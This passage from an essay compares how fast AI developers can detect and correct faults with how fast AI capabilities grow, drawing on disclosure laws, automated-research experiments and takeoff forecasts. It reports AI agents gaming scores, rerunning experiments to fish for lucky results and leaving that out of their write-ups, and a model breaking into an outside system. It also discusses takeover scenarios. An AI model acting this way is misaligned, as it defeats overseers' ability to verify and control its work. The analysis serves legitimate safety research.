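Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. At that pace, about one model every two weeks, a company would release about six models in the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email. AI time horizons currently double every 3.6 months, so 83 days is about three quarters of a doubling.

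Anthropic's fourth incident is an example of the same problem within one company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. By then it had released Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Opus 5 and given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, so any lessons from the incident came too late for all five models.

Companies choose how to split their progress into releases, so the start of the next big training run is a more useful deadline for a fix than the next release. OpenAI's goblin fix came after the next run had started.

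In September 2026, Dario Amodei worried that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If each correction took as long as the Medicare case took to reach Services Australia, there would be time for two to four in a row, even if diagnosis, repair and verification took no time.

Companies can also delay the next model until they can apply what they learned from the fault. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that both companies were slowing some releases or giving them to selected partners first, though neither was stopping.

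### What reporting deadlines can shorten

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so the laws limit only the time between detection and disclosure.

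If New York's 72-hour rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it wrote on 10 September. California's 15-day rule would have required a report 14 days earlier than that letter. For the false police tip, New York's rule would have saved six days, and Anthropic was already within California's limit. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 and 72 days that passed before the companies knew.

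Even these gains depend on the laws applying. California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The false tip almost certainly falls outside it, and the Medicare breach probably does too. Both laws also require a report to state officials rather than to the victim, so Services Australia might not have learned of the breach any sooner.

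Faster disclosure can still speed up detection at other companies, as OpenAI's announcement did at Anthropic, but only if the report becomes public or regulators pass on the warning. Companies may also be slightly less willing to search old transcripts if finding a problem starts a disclosure deadline.

Outside inspection comes closer to addressing detection, the stage that takes the most time. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Annual audits could leave a fault unnoticed for longer than any delay in the table, though they might push companies to monitor themselves better. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and wants governments to require other companies to do the same. These evaluators could report an incident soon after it happened if they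 or the company's monitors were reading the right transcripts.

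## Can alignment research speed up as fast as AI progress does?

Deadlines and audits affect how soon people hear about a fault. AI could shorten the rest of the cycle too, because the agents that speed up AI development can also search transcripts, run diagnostic experiments and write fixes. If AI progress becomes g times as fast, the doubling time falls from T to T/g. If each correction cycle becomes S times as fast, the cycle time falls from C to C/S. With both changes, the number of cycles per doubling goes from N = T/C to N × S/g.

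If S equals g, N stays the same. With seven-month doublings and six-week cycles, there are about five cycles per doubling. If both become ten times as fast, a doubling takes three weeks and a cycle about four days, so there are still about five cycles per doubling. Ten doublings contain about 50 cycles whether they take six years or seven months. So if correction speeds up as much as progress does, calendar time matters much less for iterative alignment, though it still matters for legislatures and for the long serial research that Nate Soares worries about.

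The cycles themselves have to get shorter, though, because running more of them in parallel leaves N unchanged.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that processors can share. The same arithmetic works for any job in which some parts get faster and others don't. If a fraction p of a cycle becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, a cycle that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/s. The speedup is therefore

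S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of a correction cycle 50 times faster and doesn't speed up the other 20% at all. In a six-week cycle, the fast part shrinks from almost 34 days to 16 hours, but the slow part still takes more than eight days. The whole cycle takes about nine days, so it is only about 4.6 times faster. Making the fast part 1,000 times faster instead of 50 would save about 15 more hours, while halving the slow part would save about four days.

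| Share of the cycle that AI speeds up 50-fold | Speedup of the whole cycle | Length of a six-week cycle | Most the speedup could ever be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 21 days | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times | 9 days | 5 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times | 5 days | 10 times |
| 95% | 14.5 times | 3 days | 20 times |

At today's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, alignment research needs a three-week cycle, and AI has to speed up only about half of the work to reach it. If progress accelerated to monthly doublings, research would need a six-day cycle, and AI would have to speed up about 87% of the work.

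Amdahl's law limits capability research as well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that even a hundredfold speedup of the parts AI can do would speed up overall progress only a little if other parts stay slow. So whether alignment research can keep pace depends on how the slow share of alignment work compares with the slow share of capability work.

Nobody has measured either share well. Epoch AI has made a start for AI research in general by listing over sixty of its tasks and rating how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5. Estimating p from these ratings would also require knowing how much time each task takes.

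### Which parts of a cycle stay slow?

Some repairs are already quick. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a single debugging option, reproduced them and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days. But crashes are easy to notice, and anyone can tell when they stop, while faults in a model's behavior are often hard to notice and hard to confirm as fixed.

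The largest training runs take three or four months by the usual outside estimates, no matter who designs them, so a fix that has to go in at the start of one takes at least that long to reach users. But capability researchers wait for the same runs, so long runs delay the next model as well as the next fix. Long runs reduce N only when a fix misses the start of a run, as OpenAI's goblin fix did.

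Anthropic expects human review to become the slowest part of software work if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it goes in. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which would have left people to catch the other two thirds. Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring with a backlog of flagged training tasks.

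Choosing a problem usually takes up little of a research cycle, but a bad choice wastes the whole cycle. For example, a team might spend six weeks on the wrong explanation of a fault and learn only that it was wrong. Anthropic says people are still better than Claude at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

Alignment research also has to wait for rare failures, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 are discouraging. If AI had cut the time for every step after detection to zero, Services Australia would have heard of the Medicare breach only about 1.5 times sooner. The same calculation gives 1.1 times for the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

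AI can shorten that wait, as Anthropic's one-day search for break-ins showed. Developers can also run many tests in parallel instead of waiting months for a rare event, provided the tests reproduce the conditions that cause it. If those conditions arise only in real use, the wait depends on how soon users happen to create them, and faster researchers won't shorten it.

### Agents that study supervision

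The best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision that Anthropic published in April 2026. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are, and researchers imitate that situation by having a weak model train a stronger one. A good method gets the strong model to use what it already knows instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

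In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 is the weak teacher's own performance and 1 is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

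Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. They came up with ideas, ran experiments and shared code and findings. People had chosen the problem, designed the scoring and given each agent a different, deliberately vague direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had.

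The comparison favors the agents because they could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time, which let them tune their methods to the test data. The experiment also measured how good the results were rather than how quickly a given result arrived, and five days is not much shorter than seven, so it can't be used to estimate s in Amdahl's law. It does suggest that agents can keep finding improvements on a well-defined problem after a week of human effort has produced little.

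Some of those improvements carried over to other problems. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on programming. Their second-best recovered 75% on maths but made programming performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They had tested only one idea and suspected that they had used a poor way of drawing out the larger model's judgments. They also thought that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

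If a fix that works on a small model often fails on a large one, developers have to repeat the verification stage at full scale, where training runs are slow, so the agents save less time.

The agents cheated too. On the maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the weak teacher. On the programming problems, agents bypassed the teacher by running the code to see whether it worked. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. They detected and disqualified the cheating entries, but this required someone to check for cheating.

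### Can a model choose the next step?

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can match the judgment that people still supply. It reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

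Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model has better judgment than a researcher. Even random choices of the next step might do fairly well against known mistakes.

The improvement between models is more informative, since all of them faced the same moments. The improvement was about 17 more wins out of 129, and sampling error could move each score by 8 or 9 percentage points. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred the kind of suggestion Claude models make. So the test is mild evidence that AI is getting better at choosing what to try, but it doesn't show how many detours a model would take if it ran a whole investigation.

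### Where agents have failed

Two experiments from the second half of 2026 did ask agents to run whole investigations, and the results were much worse.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarises an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on one graphics chip, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and left out the gains from repeated runs. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

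Both models reran nearly identical experiments until a run scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A researcher would therefore have to check everything the agents reported, and by Amdahl's law, a slow step like that limits how much the agents can speed up the research overall.

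GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short of its results. The models therefore struggled to carry out the idea, not just to come up with it. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress exceptionally fast and expect to repeat the test.

The agents did badly at this capability research even though it had a clear score, so a clear score can't fully explain why they had done so well at weak-to-strong supervision. The human baseline was probably much harder to beat this time. Epoch AI compared the agents with a successful published invention, whereas Anthropic compared them with a week spent tuning methods that had not worked very well. Anthropic also ran nine agents that shared their findings, on experiments that took less than two hours each.

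In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research without a clear score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 in AI model credits, additional computing credits and full web access. The human researchers then graded its paper as they would any conference submission.

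The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were poor, and the authors gave them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, then rejected them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half their AI credits unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

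Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe matter for alignment, because diagnosing an unfamiliar fault also starts with several possible explanations and no score that shows which is right. An agent that abandons the best explanation after ten hours may quickly produce a fix for the wrong cause.

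### Is Anthropic already moving twice as fast?

Agents can speed up a company without running whole investigations, since people can do the parts that agents do badly. The most detailed outside estimate of the overall effect comes from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

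The central estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the central estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or because Anthropic's models suit the benchmarks less well than its competitors' do.

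METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the second finding.

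Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by four to nine times, or perhaps ten once she allows for good ideas getting harder to find. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Improving them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it without more experiments takes nine times as much labor. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

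Alignment researchers at the same company could presumably use the same agents. If agents made people ten times as fast at 56% of a correction cycle and left the rest unchanged, the cycle would be twice as fast and N would not fall. This speedup seems achievable for a fault that is easy to see and reproduce.

But they would also need computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this increase is counted. One of the formulas he uses, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, ten times the labor gives only about 3.5 times the progress if computing power stays the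 same, but ten times the progress if computing power also rises tenfold.

Greenblatt's formula describes capability research, but alignment experiments also need computing power. If a company gave all its researchers the same agents but gave extra chips only to its capability teams, alignment research would fall behind, even if the agents were equally good at both kinds of research. So how the company divides its computing power may matter as much as what its agents can do.

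Companies can also be slow to recognise that they have sped up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The review came out in November, nearly four months after that date, which is about the time it takes time horizons to double.

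### Do the gains favor capability work?

Agents are strongest where a computer can score each attempt, as it can in much capability work. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These figures measure how fast the code runs, so they don't mean that research speeds up by the same factor. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a similar contest on a small language model, in which 18 models made 153 attempts of up to eight days each.

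Alignment research often lacks such a score. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for its experiment because that problem has one, and said that the problems in alignment research are often much "fuzzier" than those in capability research. A developer can measure how often a model blackmails a fictional engineer, but can't tell from that whether the model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of.

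Misleading scores also do more harm in alignment work than in capabilities work. If agents cheat on a test of programming ability, customers soon notice that the new model can't program. But if a training method improves a score for honesty by teaching the model to recognise honesty tests, everything will look fine until the model lies about something important. Faster agents would find such methods sooner.

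Capability research has fuzzy parts too, which makes the contrast less sharp. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed at ordinary machine-learning questions. Anthropic argues that this may not hold progress back much, because it thinks great new ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

That is also a fair description of iterative alignment. If the relevant faults visibly break something, agents should speed up fixing them about as much as they speed up capability work. Faults that stay hidden or require new concepts to understand are more worrying. Those that require new concepts would need the sort of idea that Anthropic says capability research can wait years for, and safety research may not have that long.

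### Is checking research easier than doing it?

The usual reply is that agents don't need to be good judges of alignment research, because evaluating it is easier than doing it. Agents could produce many ideas, most of them bad, and people would pick out the good ones. Anthropic suggests that this volume might make up for a lack of research taste.

The weak-to-strong experiment supports this. Wen and colleagues write that they spent "far less time" understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. AI can help with checking too. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The reviewers could therefore recognise poor research that the agents could not improve, but since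 they rejected everything, the experiment doesn't show whether they would recognise good research.

How much this helps depends on how many bad submissions people have to read. Suppose checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it. Researchers who only check agents' work can then go at most ten times as fast. If one submission in five is good, they have to check five for every success, and the speedup falls to twofold. If only one in ten is good, they save no time. Neither agent in Epoch AI's test and neither paper in the NeurIPS experiment would have passed, and misleading write-ups make each check take longer. AI reviewers could restore much of the speedup if people could trust them to reject the worst work.

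Someone also has to design the tests agents use to judge their own progress. Wen and colleagues expect this to become the main bottleneck in alignment research as agents take over proposing and trying ideas. AI doesn't yet seem to help much with designing these tests, since METR's staff found that none of the ones models designed for them were useful.

Checking may also get harder. So far Wen and colleagues can understand what their agents came up with, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. They suggest training agents to make their work legible. This might make the agents slower, but Amdahl's law implies that the whole cycle could still get faster. In the example with a nine-day cycle, halving the agents' speed would reduce the speedup from 4.6 to 4.3. If the slow fifth of the cycle were all human checking, and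 more legible work cut checking time by a quarter, the speedup would rise to 5.5 even with the slower agents.

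## How much room would a continuous but compressed takeoff leave?

Making corrections five times faster would more than keep up with today's AI progress. It might not be enough during a takeoff, depending on how long the takeoff lasts and how much capability rises in that time. Several forecasters have published estimates of both, and they all model progress as continuous, though most expect it to be very fast.

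None of them counts correction cycles, so the counts below are this reference's own. They assume a cycle takes either six weeks, the illustrative time, or a tenth of that, about four days. Six weeks is generous to the companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic took longer than that just to notice the Medicare breach and the false police tip.

Comparing the forecasts also requires a common measure of capability. *Effective compute* is the computing power used to develop an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to Davidson and Houlden (2025) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* That is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the current doubling time of METR's time horizons. So today's pace allows about 2.6 six-week cycles per doubling on either measure.

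### From a fifth of jobs to all of them

Tom Davidson's 2023 model starts from the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do a given share of human jobs. As Astral Codex Ten explains, training GPT-4 took about 10^24 calculations, and an earlier forecast had put human-level AI at about 10^35. The requirement for an AI that can do 20% of jobs must lie between the two. Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% would take between ten and a billion times more effective compute, most likely about 10,000 times.

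Two feedback loops determine how fast developers cross that gap. Impressive AI attracts investors, who pay for larger training runs, and AI does a growing share of the research that improves algorithms and chips. In Davidson's rough example of the second loop, doubling the quality of AI software when AGI arrives takes four million years of one researcher's work, and a tenth of the computing power that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it. Dividing the work among the copies gives two weeks for the first doubling, but Davidson allows about a month.

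This ignores work that has to wait for chips or training runs, so the model includes a parameter, ρ, for how well extra research labour makes up for a shortage of other things. A simple version of the standard formula gives the pace of progress as

(½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour and K is computing power, both set to 1 today. Davidson chose ρ = −0.5. If computing power stays at 1, even 100 million AI researchers can then make progress only four times as fast. (The equal weights are for illustration.)

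Davidson expects three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do 100%, which is enough for 26 six-week research cycles or about 260 four-day ones. A 10,000-fold increase in effective compute is about 13 doublings, so a team with six-week cycles gets two per doubling, only a little worse than now. Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take 1 to 12 months, which leaves the same team time for between about 0.7 and 8.7 cycles. Most of its practice would therefore be on systems from before AGI, which matter least.

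Effective compute has since grown faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating his model with newer data moves AGI to the late 2020s or early 2030s. An earlier start doesn't by itself shorten the three-year takeoff.

### A century of research in a year

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a much faster takeoff. Its companion *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best programmer and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. The next milestones are an AI that matches the best human AI researcher, then one that is vastly better, and finally superintelligence, which is vastly better than people at everything.

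They estimated how long each step would take people without AI help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the research. The first step, for example, would take people about four years. Superhuman coders would make research five times as fast, which would cut the step to almost ten months. AIs as good as the best researchers would make it 25 times as fast, which would cut the step to about two months. Because the speedup rises during the step, the estimate falls in between, at about four months.

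| Step | Time for people alone | Research speedup, from start to end | Median forecast | Six-week cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months | 2.9 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months | 2.9 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months | 3.6 |

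So 118 years of human research fit into 13 months. Over 118 years, people working without AI would have had time for about 1,000 six-week cycles, but 13 months allows only nine. To complete all 1,000 in that time, a team would have to finish each cycle in about nine hours.

In the scenario itself, as opposed to the median forecast, the last step takes one month, which is less than one cycle. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is extremely uncertain. Their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, or from two cycles to more than 600. They also say they relied heavily on intuitive judgment.

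### Three years of progress in one

Davidson now works at the research group Forethought, where he and Tom Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over AI research completely. They begin with a company that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They keep the company's computing power fixed, so all the progress comes from software. Better software gives the company more AI labour, which improves the software further.

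The result depends mostly on three things. Software progress at first becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. Software can improve by a factor of between a million and 10^16 before it reaches fundamental limits. The third parameter, r, determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down. Each time the software doubles, the next doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

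times as long as the last one, where p is smaller the more that researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. Davidson and Houlden's median is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With p at 0.5, say, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 6% shorter than the last, and an r of 0.8 makes each one 9% longer. They also lower r as the software approaches its limits, so the acceleration eventually ends.

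They repeatedly drew random values for these parameters and counted how often years of progress happened within a year or less. They put the chance of at least three years of progress within one year at about 60%, and within four months at about 40%. For at least ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% and 10%, respectively. Three years of progress means a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or ten doublings. That is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, but starting from AIs that already match human researchers.

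The table compares the three forecasts. The gain for AI 2027 uses Davidson and Houlden's rough estimate that its takeoff amounts to ten years of progress. Each pair of numbers gives the count for six-week cycles, then for four-day cycles.

| Forecast | Duration | Doublings of effective compute | Cycles | Cycles per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 20% to 100% of jobs | 3 years | 13 | 26 / 260 | 2.0 / 20 |
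| AI 2027, superhuman coder to superintelligence | 13 months | 33 | 9.4 / 94 | 0.3 / 2.8 |
| Forethought, about 60% likely | 1 year | 10 | 8.7 / 87 | 0.9 / 8.7 |
| Forethought, about 40% likely | 4 months | 10 | 2.9 / 29 | 0.3 / 2.9 |
| Forethought, about 20% likely | 1 year | 33 | 8.7 / 87 | 0.3 / 2.6 |
| Forethought, about 10% likely | 4 months | 33 | 2.9 / 29 | 0.1 / 0.9 |

Forethought's probabilities are for at least that much progress in at most that much time, so the counts in its rows are upper limits.

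With six-week cycles, both of the newer forecasts leave less than one cycle per doubling. With four-day cycles, most rows have at least today's 2.6 cycles per doubling. A team that corrects ten times faster can match today's ratio if AI progress is at most ten times its recent rate. On Davidson and Houlden's numbers, there is about a 20% chance that progress averages more than ten times the recent rate over a whole year, and about a 40% chance that it runs at nine times the recent rate or more for four months.

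Davidson and Houlden also assume that nobody pauses to understand what is happening or to check that the AI is safe. So these are the research cycles that fit if the company never waits for one to finish.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, in both directions. In December 2025 it replaced the AI 2027 model with one that put full coding automation about three to five years later and predicted a slower takeoff. In the old model, each doubling of the research speedup took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer if only the AI's judgment about which research to do improves. The new model still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. Eli Lifland's own estimate was a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, which would leave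 fewer than nine six-week research cycles. He put the chance of it taking under three years, or fewer than 26 cycles, at 60%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, long enough for about 13 six-week cycles. They later raised the figure to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

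METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed then changed the forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now think an AI that can replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. About ten six-week cycles fit between their post and the end of 2027.

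Others have moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who did much to make the case for slow takeoff, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Six to twelve months would leave time for four to nine six-week cycles.

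Much of this movement concerns when a takeoff starts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats that separately from whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does all the research. He takes METR's report as strong evidence for an earlier start but only moderate evidence for acceleration. AI now supplies much more research labour for a given level of ability than he expected, but he learned less about what that labour achieves when computing power doesn't grow with it. He thinks acceleration "could still go either way".

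### Would computing power slow it down?

The main reason to expect a longer takeoff is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need chips and time. Kokotajlo and Lifland build some of this into their forecast. They guess that superhuman coders would write code about 100 times as fast but speed up research only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

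Davidson and Houlden are more optimistic about what labour can do alone. In their formula, more labour always brings more progress, though with diminishing returns, so computing power never caps what AI researchers can achieve. Davidson's 2023 model, with ρ at −0.5, does have such a cap. METR's report is evidence against the most extreme bottlenecks, because Anthropic sped up although its training compute didn't grow any faster. But Davidson finds it more plausible that computing power caps progress at several times today's pace, and nobody can test that until AI has supplied much more labour.

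Tadepalli credits much of Anthropic's speed-up to extra computing power for experiments. If he is right, that part should fade when the company can't add chips as quickly.

Some algorithms also help much more at large scale. An architecture called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, might cut the cost of a small training run by 10% and a large one by 75%. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses these invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Forecasters estimate r partly from how fast algorithms improved while training runs were growing. A company with no extra computing power would get less out of the same algorithms, so r would be lower than estimated.

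Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, and computing power doesn't grow much in that time. But even a small effect might be enough to stop progress from accelerating. Cutting the median r of 1.2 by a fifth gives 0.96, and when r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, name training time as another obstacle, alongside computing power. If the largest runs take three or four months, a four-month takeoff has room for only one. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation in which the AIs use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, and their broad conclusion still held.

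Software might also be closer to its limits than they assume. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman doubts an estimate of AI's potential efficiency that implies an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. If software is closer to its limits, the acceleration would end sooner.

These objections make superintelligence within a year less likely, but they do much less to raise the number of cycles per doubling. If software provided half of recent progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, software alone was doubling effective compute about every seven months. An eightfold speedup in software progress, their median for the first day of full automation, would cut that to about four weeks, or 0.65 of a six-week cycle. Correction would fall behind immediately, whether r is above or below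 1. A strong enough bottleneck would prevent this only by keeping the initial speedup small. With a speedup of two, the low end of their range, a team would still get 2.6 cycles per doubling.

The same bottlenecks can slow correction, so a chip shortage won't do much for safety if a company gives most of its chips to capability research.

### A jump to some people and a slope to others

How continuous a compressed takeoff looks depends on how often someone checks. At today's pace, an auditor who visits a company once a year sees effective compute rise about tenfold between visits. If three years of progress happen in one, it rises about a thousandfold. Models exist at every level in between, but the auditor never examines them and sees what is effectively a single jump.

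Anyone who relies on news from the company is in much the same position. If ten doublings happened in four months, almost seven would fit in the 83 days that Services Australia waited to hear about the Medicare breach. Even Davidson's three years would feel short from outside, and Astral Codex Ten joked that they would leave journalists time for a few articles calling the fears overblown. Outsiders might also have little to see, because Davidson and Houlden's scenario is set inside one company. Forethought's podcast makes the related point that a software-driven takeoff is harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories. Governments can watch a factory being built and stop deliveries to it, but improving an algorithm doesn't require construction.

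The same months could feel long to the researchers themselves. Cotra compares Anthropic's researchers to people in "a time warp bubble" who live through ten days for every day outside. She distinguishes this from giving each researcher a team of ten, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring any number of people. If she is right, AI gives researchers something very like serial time, which Nate Soares thinks alignment lacks. A researcher in that bubble might well finish a six-week cycle in about four days.

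AIs doing research would have even longer. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does ten years of thinking in four months. If effective compute doubles ten times in those four months, it doubles once per year of the AI's thinking. Measured this way, progress is as smooth and slow as people who hope for a gradual takeoff have in mind, but humans would still see all ten doublings in four months.

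But they would also spend most of it waiting. A three-month training run would last seven and a half of the AI's years. Cotra's figure of ten is also for capability research, so it doesn't directly measure the speed of correction. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace covers the summer of 2026, when the company took 72 days to notice a false tip to the police. Its researchers may have been working faster, but nobody was reading the relevant transcript.

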